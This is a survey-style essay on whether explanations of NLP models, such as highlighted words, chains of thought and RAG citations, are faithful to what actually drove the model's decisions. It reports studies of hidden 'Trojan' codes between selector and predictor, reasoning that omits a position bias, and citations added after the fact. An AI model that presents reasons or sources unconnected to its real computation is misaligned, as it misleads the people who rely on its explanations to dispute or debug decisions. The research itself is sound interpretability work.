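Jacovi and colleagues recommend filling in every part of the story that bears on the outcome. For the review, that would mean stating how the classifier interpreted "Mexican". They acknowledge that many neural networks contain no system of symbols for such a statement to describe. A simple description, such as "it treats the word as a type of cuisine", may therefore be only roughly true, or false.

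### Coherence as the measure of success

This difficulty helps explain why the later paper changes the standard. For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, meaning a set of beliefs about the system that further observations do not contradict. A reader who expects "Indian" to get a different label, and then sees that it doesn't, has to revise those beliefs. Explaining therefore takes several rounds, in which the reader tests a guess, finds where it fails and tries again.

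The earlier paper treated faithfulness as half of what a good explanation needs. The later one calls it "useful but not necessary". It argues that a completely faithful explanation is probably impossible to read, and that people accept each other's explanations every day without a guarantee that they are correct.

An explanation can fail one standard and meet the other. Suppose a tool highlights "Nasdaq" in business headlines, although the classifier ignores that word and responds to "shares". The highlight is unfaithful, so it can't have aligned faithfulness. But if the two words always appear together in the headlines a reader sees, the belief that "Nasdaq" leads to Business will fit all of them. The explanation therefore meets the later standard, at least until the reader sees a headline with "Nasdaq" but not "shares".

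Much then depends on how hard anyone looks for contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues say that a reader may accept an explanation once a sufficient search has found none, and they let society or regulators decide what is sufficient. A judge who sees one forecast for one defendant has almost no chance to search. An explanation could still convince the judge while being wrong about the model, which is the danger that Jacovi and Goldberg described in 2020.

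A small search can miss what caused a language model's answer, even when the model first writes out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. A reader of any single answer would have seen an argument for B and nothing that conflicted with it, and would have had to compare differently ordered questions to find the cause.

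Barez and colleagues, unlike Jacovi and colleagues, require a faithful explanation to be true. They define it as a correct but simplified causal account that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It doesn't have to cover every internal computation, and both groups agree that a readable explanation has to leave things out.

In practice the gap may be narrower. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the usual tests of faithfulness also look for contradictions over a limited number of inputs. One test checks whether a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original. But a research team can run thousands of such comparisons, while the person reading a highlight usually can't run any. Coherence with the few cases they have seen is a weak substitute for a faithful explanation if they want to dispute a decision.

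### Readings that nobody measured

Jacovi and Goldberg did not ask anyone how they read a highlight. They call the first six claims reasonable and the last two unlikely, but give no data for either judgement. Their list also omits two important readings. It has no claim that the decision would have been different without the marked words, and no claim that involves a foil, although they discuss foils later in the paper. In the business headline example, these two readings gave different highlights from the one based on sufficiency.

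Jacovi and colleagues, citing the same research on text marking as Schuff and colleagues, note that people also mark definitions and unclear passages they mean to look into later. A reader could attribute any of these purposes to a model, so the list could easily grow.

The criticism of select-predict models mostly holds despite this objection. If readers infer any of claims 1 to 6, the design doesn't guarantee that they are right, and adding more claims to the list would not change that. The objection is a bigger problem for any design that its makers describe as aligned, because they need to know which claim people actually infer. Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, which makes its decision from the full text before choosing words to highlight, is meant to supply evidence. They say that readers can only take its highlights as evidence. But two procedures can produce identical highlights,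 and a reader who doesn't know which procedure was used has no reason to read them differently.

Readings probably also vary from person to person. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a classifier's decisions about items such as wines, each described by five attributes. Some trials came with scores for how important each attribute was, but the scores did not show which label an attribute favoured. Students used these scores in three ways:

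- Some looked up the most important attributes and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- Some guessed which label each attribute favoured and added up the scores.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the attributes' values, which is a mistake.

When the scores also showed a direction, towards or against a label, everyone added them up. A plain highlight gives readers even less information than scores without a direction, since it doesn't show size either. But these scores were presented as tables of numbers, and the strategies are ways of predicting an output, which is not quite the same as beliefs about what caused it.

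Jacovi and Goldberg write that the expected purpose depends heavily on the task and on what the explanation is for. They name three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and getting advice when one doesn't know the answer. Each use needs different claims to be true. Someone who disputes a decision by saying "the model wrongly ignored this word" relies on claim 6, because an unmarked word may still have played a part if the highlight is incomplete. A developer asks whether the model looked at the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, which makes sense only if the predictor, not the selector, drew the conclusion.

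The best reply to the objection that readers vary is to define alignment for a particular group of readers with a particular purpose. This keeps the idea but makes it less general. A designer who called a method human-aligned would have to say for whom, and find out how those people read its highlights.

### Telling the reader instead

If readers misunderstand a highlight, explaining it to them might be easier than rebuilding the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument assumes that designers can't control what readers attribute to a model, which seems too strong. Jacovi and colleagues themselves list three ways to deal with people's habit of treating software as a mind: adapt the system to the habit, tell people accurately what the system can do, or explain that there is no mind at work, as one would when explaining how a plane flies. The last two change the reader's beliefs without changing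 the model.

A caption can help only if there is something true and useful to put in it. For a select-predict model with an unrestricted selector, a designer could not truthfully promise any of claims 1 to 6, except in the narrow sense that the words were enough for the predictor. The honest caption would be "The second part of the model received only these words." That would prevent some misunderstandings, but readers still wouldn't know whether an unmarked word influenced the decision.

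Experiments also give some reason to doubt that instructions are enough. In their second study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people a tutorial on the display and kept only the 335 who passed questions about it, excluding 165 others. They then fitted models of the different strategies to people's predictions. When the display showed importance scores without a direction, 22 to 35 percent of sessions best matched a strategy of ignoring the scores, and 37 to 39 percent best matched adding them up. Scores with a direction again led only to adding up. Showing directions thus led people to a single strategy, which the tutorial had not done, although their predictions were only marginally better with directions than without.

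Goldberg has since studied the question with reasoning texts. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) marked one sentence in a model's reasoning about a simple maths problem and asked participants which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They had found the answer by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and having the model write the marked sentence again. The instructions explained this test, and each question showed how the marked sentence would begin if the influential one were missing. The 80 participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Those who spent longer on a question or had a technical background did no better.

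One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option had already mentioned the 60 metres, but the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the option with the number had made no difference, presumably because the number was also in the problem itself. "Profit" and "shares" are a similar case, since a backup prevents either word from being a but-for cause. A participant who chose the sentence with the number may have been thinking about where the information could have come from, even though the instructions asked about deletion.

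The participants' errors were partly shared. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and on those questions the most popular option was right only 40 percent of the time. People's readings therefore overlap to some extent, which should help a designer who wants to find out what people expect. But Levy and colleagues told participants which causal question to answer, not how the model tends to use its own sentences, so better teaching might still work.

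*Explanation Navigator* proposes a middle course of correcting people's assumptions in conversation as they come up. This resembles the repeated rounds of testing that Jacovi and colleagues recommend. None of these studies ran a direct comparison, which would show the same highlights to several groups, give each group a caption with a different claim, and measure what they conclude about the model.

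### Who decides what a highlight claims

Some researchers have adopted the idea of alignment without testing it. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) trains models for fact-checking and question answering to produce explanations that resemble passages marked by people. It assumes, citing Jacovi and Goldberg, that these passages fit human expectations, but adds that such a fit is not its goal. The assumption is reasonable for these tasks because annotators marked the information someone would need to reach the answer, but it has little bearing on what readers infer when a model does the marking.

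Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) refine this proposal in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. They divide an explanation into evidence, which is any information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which gives that evidence meaning. They argue that only an interpretation can have aligned faithfulness. In the headline example, the evidence is the yellow background on "profit". "This word was enough for Business" is a faithful interpretation of that highlight, but "without this word the label would have changed" is not.

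Rizzo and colleagues suggest scoring the faithfulness of the whole explanation as

$$\Phi=\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\phi_i$$

where i runs over the steps of the model's computation that involve the evidence. The factor ε is how much of a step the evidence can account for, and φ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. The sum doesn't mention the reader. To measure what Jacovi and Goldberg care about, a researcher would have to score the interpretation that readers actually hold, which may differ from the one that the designer had in mind.

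Rizzo and colleagues also warn that attributing purposes can hurt as well as help, since it can lead people to interpretations that sound right but are false. This is a reason not to treat the reader's expectation as the standard of truth. Rizzo and colleagues define plausibility as how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of how the model works, which is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's "alignment" than to their "plausibility".

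The most direct challenge is about who should choose the claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call Jacovi and Goldberg's paper a "close precedent" and agree that a highlight does not determine its own meaning. Researchers have one test for whether the marked words are enough to support the decision and another for whether the decision depends on them. If s(x) is the model's score for its decision on the full text x, and R is the set of marked words, the tests compute

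$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model receives only the marked words, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the model receives everything except them. A good highlight should have a small sufficiency value and a large comprehensiveness value.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. We can show this with the business headline, using Business's lead over the runner-up as the score. For the full headline, this lead is 8 − 3 = 5.

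| Marked words | Lead with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Lead without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| profit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| profit, chip | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The shorter highlight is more faithful by the first test and the longer one by the second. Neither test contains an error, so more careful measurement won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide which claim the highlight is meant to convey.

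Jacovi and Goldberg use readers' expectations to decide which causal reading a highlight must match. Shanklin and colleagues instead want the choice justified by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and the purposes it serves. This makes a choice possible even when readers disagree or nobody has asked them, and it avoids building a system around a mistake that many readers make.

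Shanklin and colleagues apply the approach to letters telling applicants that they have been refused credit. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. Under official guidance, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved profile among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in this method but does not settle others.

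The applicant's reading still matters, however. The letters are meant partly to make discrimination harder to hide, and an accurate list of factors helps a lot with that. They are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can correct errors or improve their chances. An applicant who reads the letter for that purpose will probably take the first reason as the thing to change. But a factor with a large Shapley value need not be a but-for cause. "Profit" received half of the credit for the label Business, but the label would have been the same without it. Similarly, an applicant could fix the first factor on the list and be refused again.

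## Tests of whether highlighted words drive the model's decision

A select-predict model counts as faithful because its predictor receives only the highlighted text, but the meaning of the highlighted words may still play no part in its decision. A selector that has already computed the answer can encode it in other features of that text, such as the number of highlighted words, their positions or the punctuation included with them.

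Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a "Trojan explanation" when it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. Suppose a selector has learned to mark the first word of a headline for Business, the second for Sci/Tech and the third for World. Given "Taiwan chip maker's shares jump on record profit", it marks "Taiwan", and the predictor outputs Business because the mark is on the first word. The highlight is still faithful in the accepted sense, but a reader would look for a link between Taiwan and business news that the predictor did not make.

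The selector might also use other codes, such as passing on commas for one class and full stops for another, or passing on words that fit none of the other classes, so that the predictor chooses the remaining one.

Ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone intending it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalise every feature the selector passes on. They proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector computes the class and encodes it in the position of the feature it selects, and the predictor decodes the class from that position.

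They also showed this with L2X, which trains the two parts together. L2X identified handwritten digits correctly 96 percent of the time while passing on only one pixel per image. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the answer must have come mainly from the pixel's position.

### What the marks reveal without the words

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes in three select-predict models for text: the original by Lei and colleagues, a 2019 variant by Bastings and colleagues, and a version by Jain and colleagues that trains the two parts separately. Their first test used a new classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, the list of zeros and ones without the words.

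In their second test, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a classifier only the length of the text, the number of capital letters and the counts of a few characters such as commas, dashes and brackets. They compared counts from the highlighted text with the same counts from the full text. The table gives the percentage of decisions that the classifiers predicted correctly, with ranges across the models Jacovi and Goldberg managed to train.

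| Dataset | Guessing | Mask alone | Counts, full text | Counts, highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 25 | 35–42 | 41 | 43–48 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50 | 54–69 | 51 | 52–58 |
| Elec (electronics reviews) | 50 | 58–61 | 56 | 58–60 |
| 20News (newsgroup topics) | 5 | 9–11 | 9 | 10–13 |

Predictions from the mask were more accurate than guessing on all four datasets, and the counts predicted the decision better when they came from the highlighted text. The separately trained model usually revealed less about the decision, but predictions from its mask were still more accurate than guessing. However, on Evidence Inference, a dataset with three labels, predictions from the mask of the model by Lei and colleagues were correct 33.5 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

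These results show that the highlights contained the information, but not that the predictors used it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this and claim only that nothing in the design prevents predictors from using it. A selector that marks only relevant words could produce the same results. If film reviewers tend to put praise at the start and complaints at the end, the positions of the right phrases will also reveal the label. Similarly, a selector that picks company names for the Business category will pass on more capital letters. To show that a predictor uses this information, someone would have to change the pattern of marks while keeping the words the same, and see whether the decision changes.

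### Deciding features left unmarked

With made-up data, researchers know which features matter and can count how often a highlight leaves one out. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, imagine a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm ones. Temperature always matters, because it determines which sales count. But suppose the selector leaves temperature unmarked on every warm day, and the software replaces unmarked values with zero. The predictor can then learn that zero means "warm" and still get the right answer.

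Ellinson and colleagues proved that such a pair can stay just as accurate while omitting the deciding feature at least as often as the most common case occurs. They tested this on examples made of eleven random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. Each sign occurred half the time, so the selector could in theory omit the eleventh number in half of all examples. INVASE, which trains both parts together, marked it in about 51 percent of examples, and L2X in about 58 percent.

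Their own method replaces unmarked values with random values drawn from the data, so the predictor has trouble telling a replacement from a real value. It typically marked the deciding number every time. REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues that first trains the predictor on randomly hidden inputs, also marked it every time. These results are stronger evidence that a code was in use than the mask-only test, because a change that removes the code also removes the omissions. The data were numbers rather than text, but a blank in place of a hidden word could serve as the same kind of signal.

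### Collusion in text models

Researchers still find the problem in text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a beer review that a select-predict model correctly labelled positive for appearance, although it had marked only a full stop. They call the example cherry-picked but argue that the cause is general. Even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, a selector that happens to pick them more often from positive ones creates a link between full stops and positive labels. The predictor learns this link, and its feedback then trains the selector to strengthen it.

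In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used a selector that passed on a random tenth of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58 percent accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real information about the beer. The first predictor had learned meaningless patterns, and it did much worse on new reviews. The experiment shows how easily a predictor adopts such patterns, which makes collusion possible. It doesn't show collusion, because the selector picked at random and there was no code for the predictor to learn.

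A second experiment tested models whose selectors had learned to help the predictor. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker to pick words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label, and it often succeeded. When they also trained the predictor to treat the attacker's choices as uninformative, the success rate fell to around 50 percent. Some of the attacker's early success may have been legitimate, because many reviews contain both praise and criticism. The extra training also brought the highlights closer to those made by people. For beer appearance, with about a tenth of the words marked, the score for overlap with human highlights rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100 while accuracy rose only from 79.7 to 82.8 percent, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how plausible its highlights are.

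*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports collusion in most of its training runs, with a selector that picked whole sentences. The code was usually the sentence's position, often the first in the document. The researchers then checked where in the document the selections for each class fell, and rejected versions of the model in which the classes differed too much. This check can detect a position code, but not one that uses punctuation or particular words.

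Designers have tried many other repairs. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several. One adds a third network that reads the unmarked text, and another adds a module, trained on full texts, that keeps the selection consistent with the whole input. Most of this work uses networks far smaller than today's chat models, so its error rates don't apply to them.

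A general test for codes has also turned out to be easy to pass. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs with randomly hidden features. Random hiding can't carry a code, so the evaluator has to learn what the visible features indicate. If it can't recover the label from a highlight, the highlight probably contains a code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that had access only to the model's final labels and highlighted words typical of texts with each label. For film reviews, ten such words let the evaluator recover the label 83.7 percent of the time, enough to pass. The words were evidence for the label, but the test didn't check whether the model had relied on them.

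### A reason the selector does not show

Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector "dominant" when it decides the label itself and then shows words other than its real reason. They illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

Suppose the model labels this review negative, and "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label in its training data than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". The selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid giving a country's name as a reason to call a review negative. So the selector bases its decision on "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". If the review had said "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the label would have been positive.

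Some made-up numbers show why the predictor goes along with this. Suppose 60 percent of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but 90 percent of those that also contain "Iran" are. If the selector marks "disappointed" only when "Iran" is present, then

$$P(\text{negative}\mid\text{"disappointed" marked})=P(\text{negative}\mid\text{"disappointed" and "Iran" present})=0.9$$

The predictor never receives "Iran" as input, but it learns that a review with "disappointed" marked is negative 90 percent of the time. The word is as informative as the hidden reason because the hidden reason determines when the word appears.

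In this example the predictor does respond to the marked word, so testing the mask or counting punctuation may not reveal the problem. Because the word looks like a sensible reason, a reader would probably conclude that the model had misunderstood a mild complaint, and would not suspect that it would have given a different label without the name of a country. Someone could find this out by changing the unmarked words and rerunning the whole model, including the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg did not measure how often this happens in trained models.

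The same doubt affects anyone who wants to dispute a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that label a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only "nice", while the other highlights enough of the review to summarise it. A customer who claims that the product's sturdiness played no part can't check this against the first highlight, because the selector read the whole review before choosing "nice". The second model's selector also read the whole review, so its highlight has the same problem, even though it seems a safer basis for the claim.

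Early select-predict models also made more mistakes than similar classifiers that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for the three models on nine datasets, where the number of errors ranged from no higher to roughly three times as high. People can usually highlight their reasons without getting worse at the decision, so a reader might not expect the extra errors. The comparisons are from 2016 to 2020 and mix different kinds of network, so they are mainly of historical interest.

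### Sources cited but not used

Many language models now cite whole passages instead of highlighting individual words. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them, often with a numbered citation after each statement. Like a highlight, a citation presents part of the input as what mattered.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also causally influenced the statement. This definition of faithfulness is stricter than the accepted one for highlights. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany might write the answer from memory, then cite a passage that agrees. The citation would be correct but not faithful, because the passage had no influence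 on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

To look for it, they gave questions and retrieved passages to Command R+, a model built for answering with citations. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and asked again. The new answer repeated the phrase in about two thirds of the runs. In those runs, the model cited the altered passage for the phrase 12 percent of the time if the passage was random, 57 percent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else.

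Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the copied words. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave essentially the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

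For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the citation moved in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on one based on other web pages. Without the copied words, the citation never moved. These rates are far below 57 percent, but the two studies differ in model and prompt, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every run.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without the copied words was 100 percent. Counting any citation of the altered passage gave rates of 79 to 90 percent, which therefore don't show that the copied words attracted citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence being tested, the copied words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat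 and colleagues also set out to count citations for the copied phrase, so their 55 percent may not have this error, but they had no control to confirm it.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web-based questions. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

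A citation that moves to a passage after four words are copied into it is strong evidence that the model matches citations to wording, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from. The model may have taken the name "Heath Ledger" from the article about him both times, or from its memory both times. Khan and Bhuyan add that the altered passage did contain the words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it.

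### Looking inside a model that cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal computation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. The method, called activation patching, shows which parts of the model a behaviour depends on.

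The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important influences, although one would expect it to be if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss also restored over 90 percent of missing citations by making the parts of the model that favoured citing 20 percent stronger, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. They conclude that the process that determines whether a model cites can run alongside the one that produces its answer. Their detailed analysis covers one model and very short documents, and it examines whether the model cites at all, not which of several passages it cites.

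Removing passages is a simpler test. In one case from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model had to say whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both as American and cited exactly the two documents that contained the facts. The researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed either the answer or the list of citations.

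This single example shows that a perfect list of sources can differ from the list of documents that affected the output. It doesn't show that the weak source went unused, because the model may also have known the same fact from memory, just as "profit" and "shares" can substitute for each other. The seven uncited documents may have affected only the citations, not the answer.

### Laws named as reasons

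A judge who cites a law normally means that the decision depends on it, so readers are especially inclined to assume the same when a model cites one. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, told seven open models to name the legal authority for each verdict, and the models named the correct one in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. The researchers then changed the authority but kept the facts of the case the same. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters. The model must decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture.

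| Cases | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights and US Supreme Court | The article or area of law in the question | 30–77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in the question | 43–50% |
| US precedents | The name of the cited case, which became "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% |

A model can correctly give the same verdict under both articles, since the same facts can violate both or neither. When a verdict does change, the cause may be the wording of the question rather than legal reasoning. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, changing the article altered 31 to 59 percent of verdicts, but rewording the question alone altered 14 to 23 percent. Most of the tests used only 30 cases per model, so the figures for individual models are rough.

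The timing of the citations provides little evidence about whether the verdict depended on the cited authority. Sadhu and colleagues tracked when each model's internal state settled on a verdict and found that it never did so before the model had named the authority. But the question already contained the authority and the instructions required the model to name it, so the model would have named it early whether or not the verdict depended on it.

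The low rate for US precedents has a less troubling explanation than the paper's title suggests. The models had to choose which of five statements described the cited case's ruling. Replacing the case's name left the surrounding text and all five statements unchanged, so a model that understood the text might not need the name. A reader who assumed that replacing the name would change the model's choice would usually be wrong, even if the model had chosen the ruling by reading the text around the name.

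## Highlights built to show evidence or a contrast

Much of the trouble with select-predict models comes from the order of their steps, because a selector that works before the decision can influence it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. Their procedure, predict-select-verify, works like this:

1. The predictor reads the full text and decides on a label.
2. The selector picks some of the words.
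3. The predictor reads those words alone. If it gives the same label, the highlight stands. If not, the selector has to pick other words.

The selector runs after the model has made its decision, so it can't affect that decision. Adding highlights also doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, since the label comes from the full text. Of the eight claims a reader might infer from a highlight, Jacovi and Goldberg say that this procedure guarantees the first three: the marked words support the decision, the model chose them after deciding, and they are enough for the decision. It doesn't guarantee that the marked words are the only ones that affected the decision.

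Claims 2 and 3 follow from the steps. Claim 1 is true of the marked words as a group, but not necessarily of each word. In the headline about the Taiwanese chip maker, "profit" and "chip" pass the check as a pair, even though "chip" favours Sci/Tech.

The check also lets the selector choose among many highlights. "Profit", "shares" and the entire headline all pass. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that a verified highlight can be useless. Marking only "nice" in the long review of a book holder would tell a reader very little, even if the word passed.

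### A reason that passes without being the cause

The review of the film about Iran shows what the guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose the predictor gives each word a score and labels the review negative if the total is below zero. "Interesting" scores 3, "disappointed" scores −1, "Iran" scores −4 and every other word scores zero.

| What the predictor reads | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The full review | −2 | Negative |
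| Only "disappointed" | −1 | Negative |
| The review without "disappointed" | −1 | Negative |
| The review with "Hawaii" instead of "Iran" | 2 | Positive |

A selector that has learned to imitate human highlights will pick "disappointed", and the word will pass. All three guaranteed claims will then be true. "Disappointed" is a sufficient reason for the label, but deleting it doesn't change the label. Replacing "Iran" does, so the highlight misses the but-for cause.

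A word can fail the but-for test and still be a cause. Harding and colleagues consider a version of the suntan story in which Alice went to both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. She would have been tanned without the salon, yet we might still want to call it a cause, and several theories of causation are designed to allow for such backups. The case for calling "disappointed" a cause is weaker. The salon would have tanned Alice even if it had rained in Rome, but "disappointed" would not have made this review negative without "Iran", because "interesting" outweighs it. The check did not show this because it hid "interesting" along with the other words.

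A designer could add another check that deletes the marked words and requires the label to change. This check would reject "disappointed". It would also reject "profit" alone in the business headline, so the selector would have to mark "shares" too.

### Adding words until the decision returns

To make the marked words more informative, Jacovi and Goldberg add a foil. Suppose a user sees the label c but thinks that another label, ĉ, would have been right. The user marks some words, h, as evidence for ĉ, and the predictor reads only those. If it doesn't answer ĉ, the user learns that the model doesn't treat these words as evidence for the foil. If it does, the method looks for the smallest addition that restores the actual decision:

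$$h_c=\underset{h+h_\Delta}{\arg\min}\;|h+h_\Delta|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |h_\Delta|>0\ \text{ and }\ m\big((h+h_\Delta)\odot x\big)=c$$

Here m is the predictor, x is the full text, ⊙ means the predictor receives only the marked words, and h with the subscript Δ is the set of added words. The paper's step-by-step summary reverses the condition for starting this search, but its definition and examples match the version given here.

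In the business headline, a user who expected Sci/Tech might mark "chip", which alone scores 3 for Sci/Tech and 1 for Business. Adding either "profit" or "shares" makes it 4 to 3 for Business. Adding "Taiwan" only raises Business to 2, which is not enough. The finished highlight shows "chip" in one style and "profit" in another, to show that "chip" pointed to Sci/Tech until "profit" outweighed it.

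The earlier contrastive highlight marked "profit", "shares" and "Taiwan" because it included everything that favoured the decision over the foil. This one includes only the minimum needed to decide between them. A reader who knows only that a highlight is contrastive can't tell which kind it is.

Software can also make the user's choices, trying every other label as the foil and starting from the longest highlight that produces that label. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a news item titled "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". A classifier labeled it Sci/Tech, though the correct label was Business. The longest highlight that produced Business was the body of the article without the title. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title was enough to change the label back to Sci/Tech.

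A developer can learn from this that the title caused the classifier's mistake. However, each of the three was enough to change the label only when added to the body, which is different from being enough alone. None of them has to be a but-for cause either, because deleting one leaves the other two in place. "Siemens" is also the first word of the body, so a second mention of the name was enough to change the label. The body alone may already have been close to the classifier's boundary between labels.

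Jacovi and Goldberg suggest using the method to settle disputes. They argue that if the user's words produce the foil, the model provably considered those words as evidence for it. The test shows how the model responds to the words alone but, as with "disappointed", it doesn't show what they contributed when the model processed the whole text.

The search can take a lot of computation. The Siemens item has 42 words, which allow about 4.4 trillion different highlights, or 903 if a highlight has to be a single unbroken run. Finding the longest highlight that gives the foil is slow, but once the body is marked, testing the ten words of the title one by one is quick. Jacovi and Goldberg use brute force, which is practical only for short texts or a restricted choice of highlights.

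### Reading text that is mostly blanks

All these checks make a model read text with most of the words missing, unlike the text it normally sees. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that models can respond strangely to such fragments. They kept removing the word that seemed least important as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, a model had to answer a question about a passage. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", but the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

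Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. With these inputs, people's score on the questions about passages fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. When they saw a shortened question next to one cut to the same length at random, they preferred the model's version only 54 percent of the time.

"Did" would pass predict-select-verify, because the word alone is enough for the model to give the same answer, and the selector could pick it after the model had decided. Jacovi and Goldberg regard the experiment as an example of successful debugging. A developer does learn something from it, but a user learns almost nothing about why the model gave that answer to the full question.

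Feng and colleagues attribute the results partly to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. After they added this training, the shortest version of a question that still got the same answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, with almost no change in accuracy on normal questions.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that blanks cause the kind of misalignment that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. They imagine a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, masking software compares the model's output for the word with its output for a blank. Training on this task included no blanks, so the model's output for a blank depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started with. Hase and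 colleagues reasonably assume, but did not test, that readers expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its data rather than such accidents.

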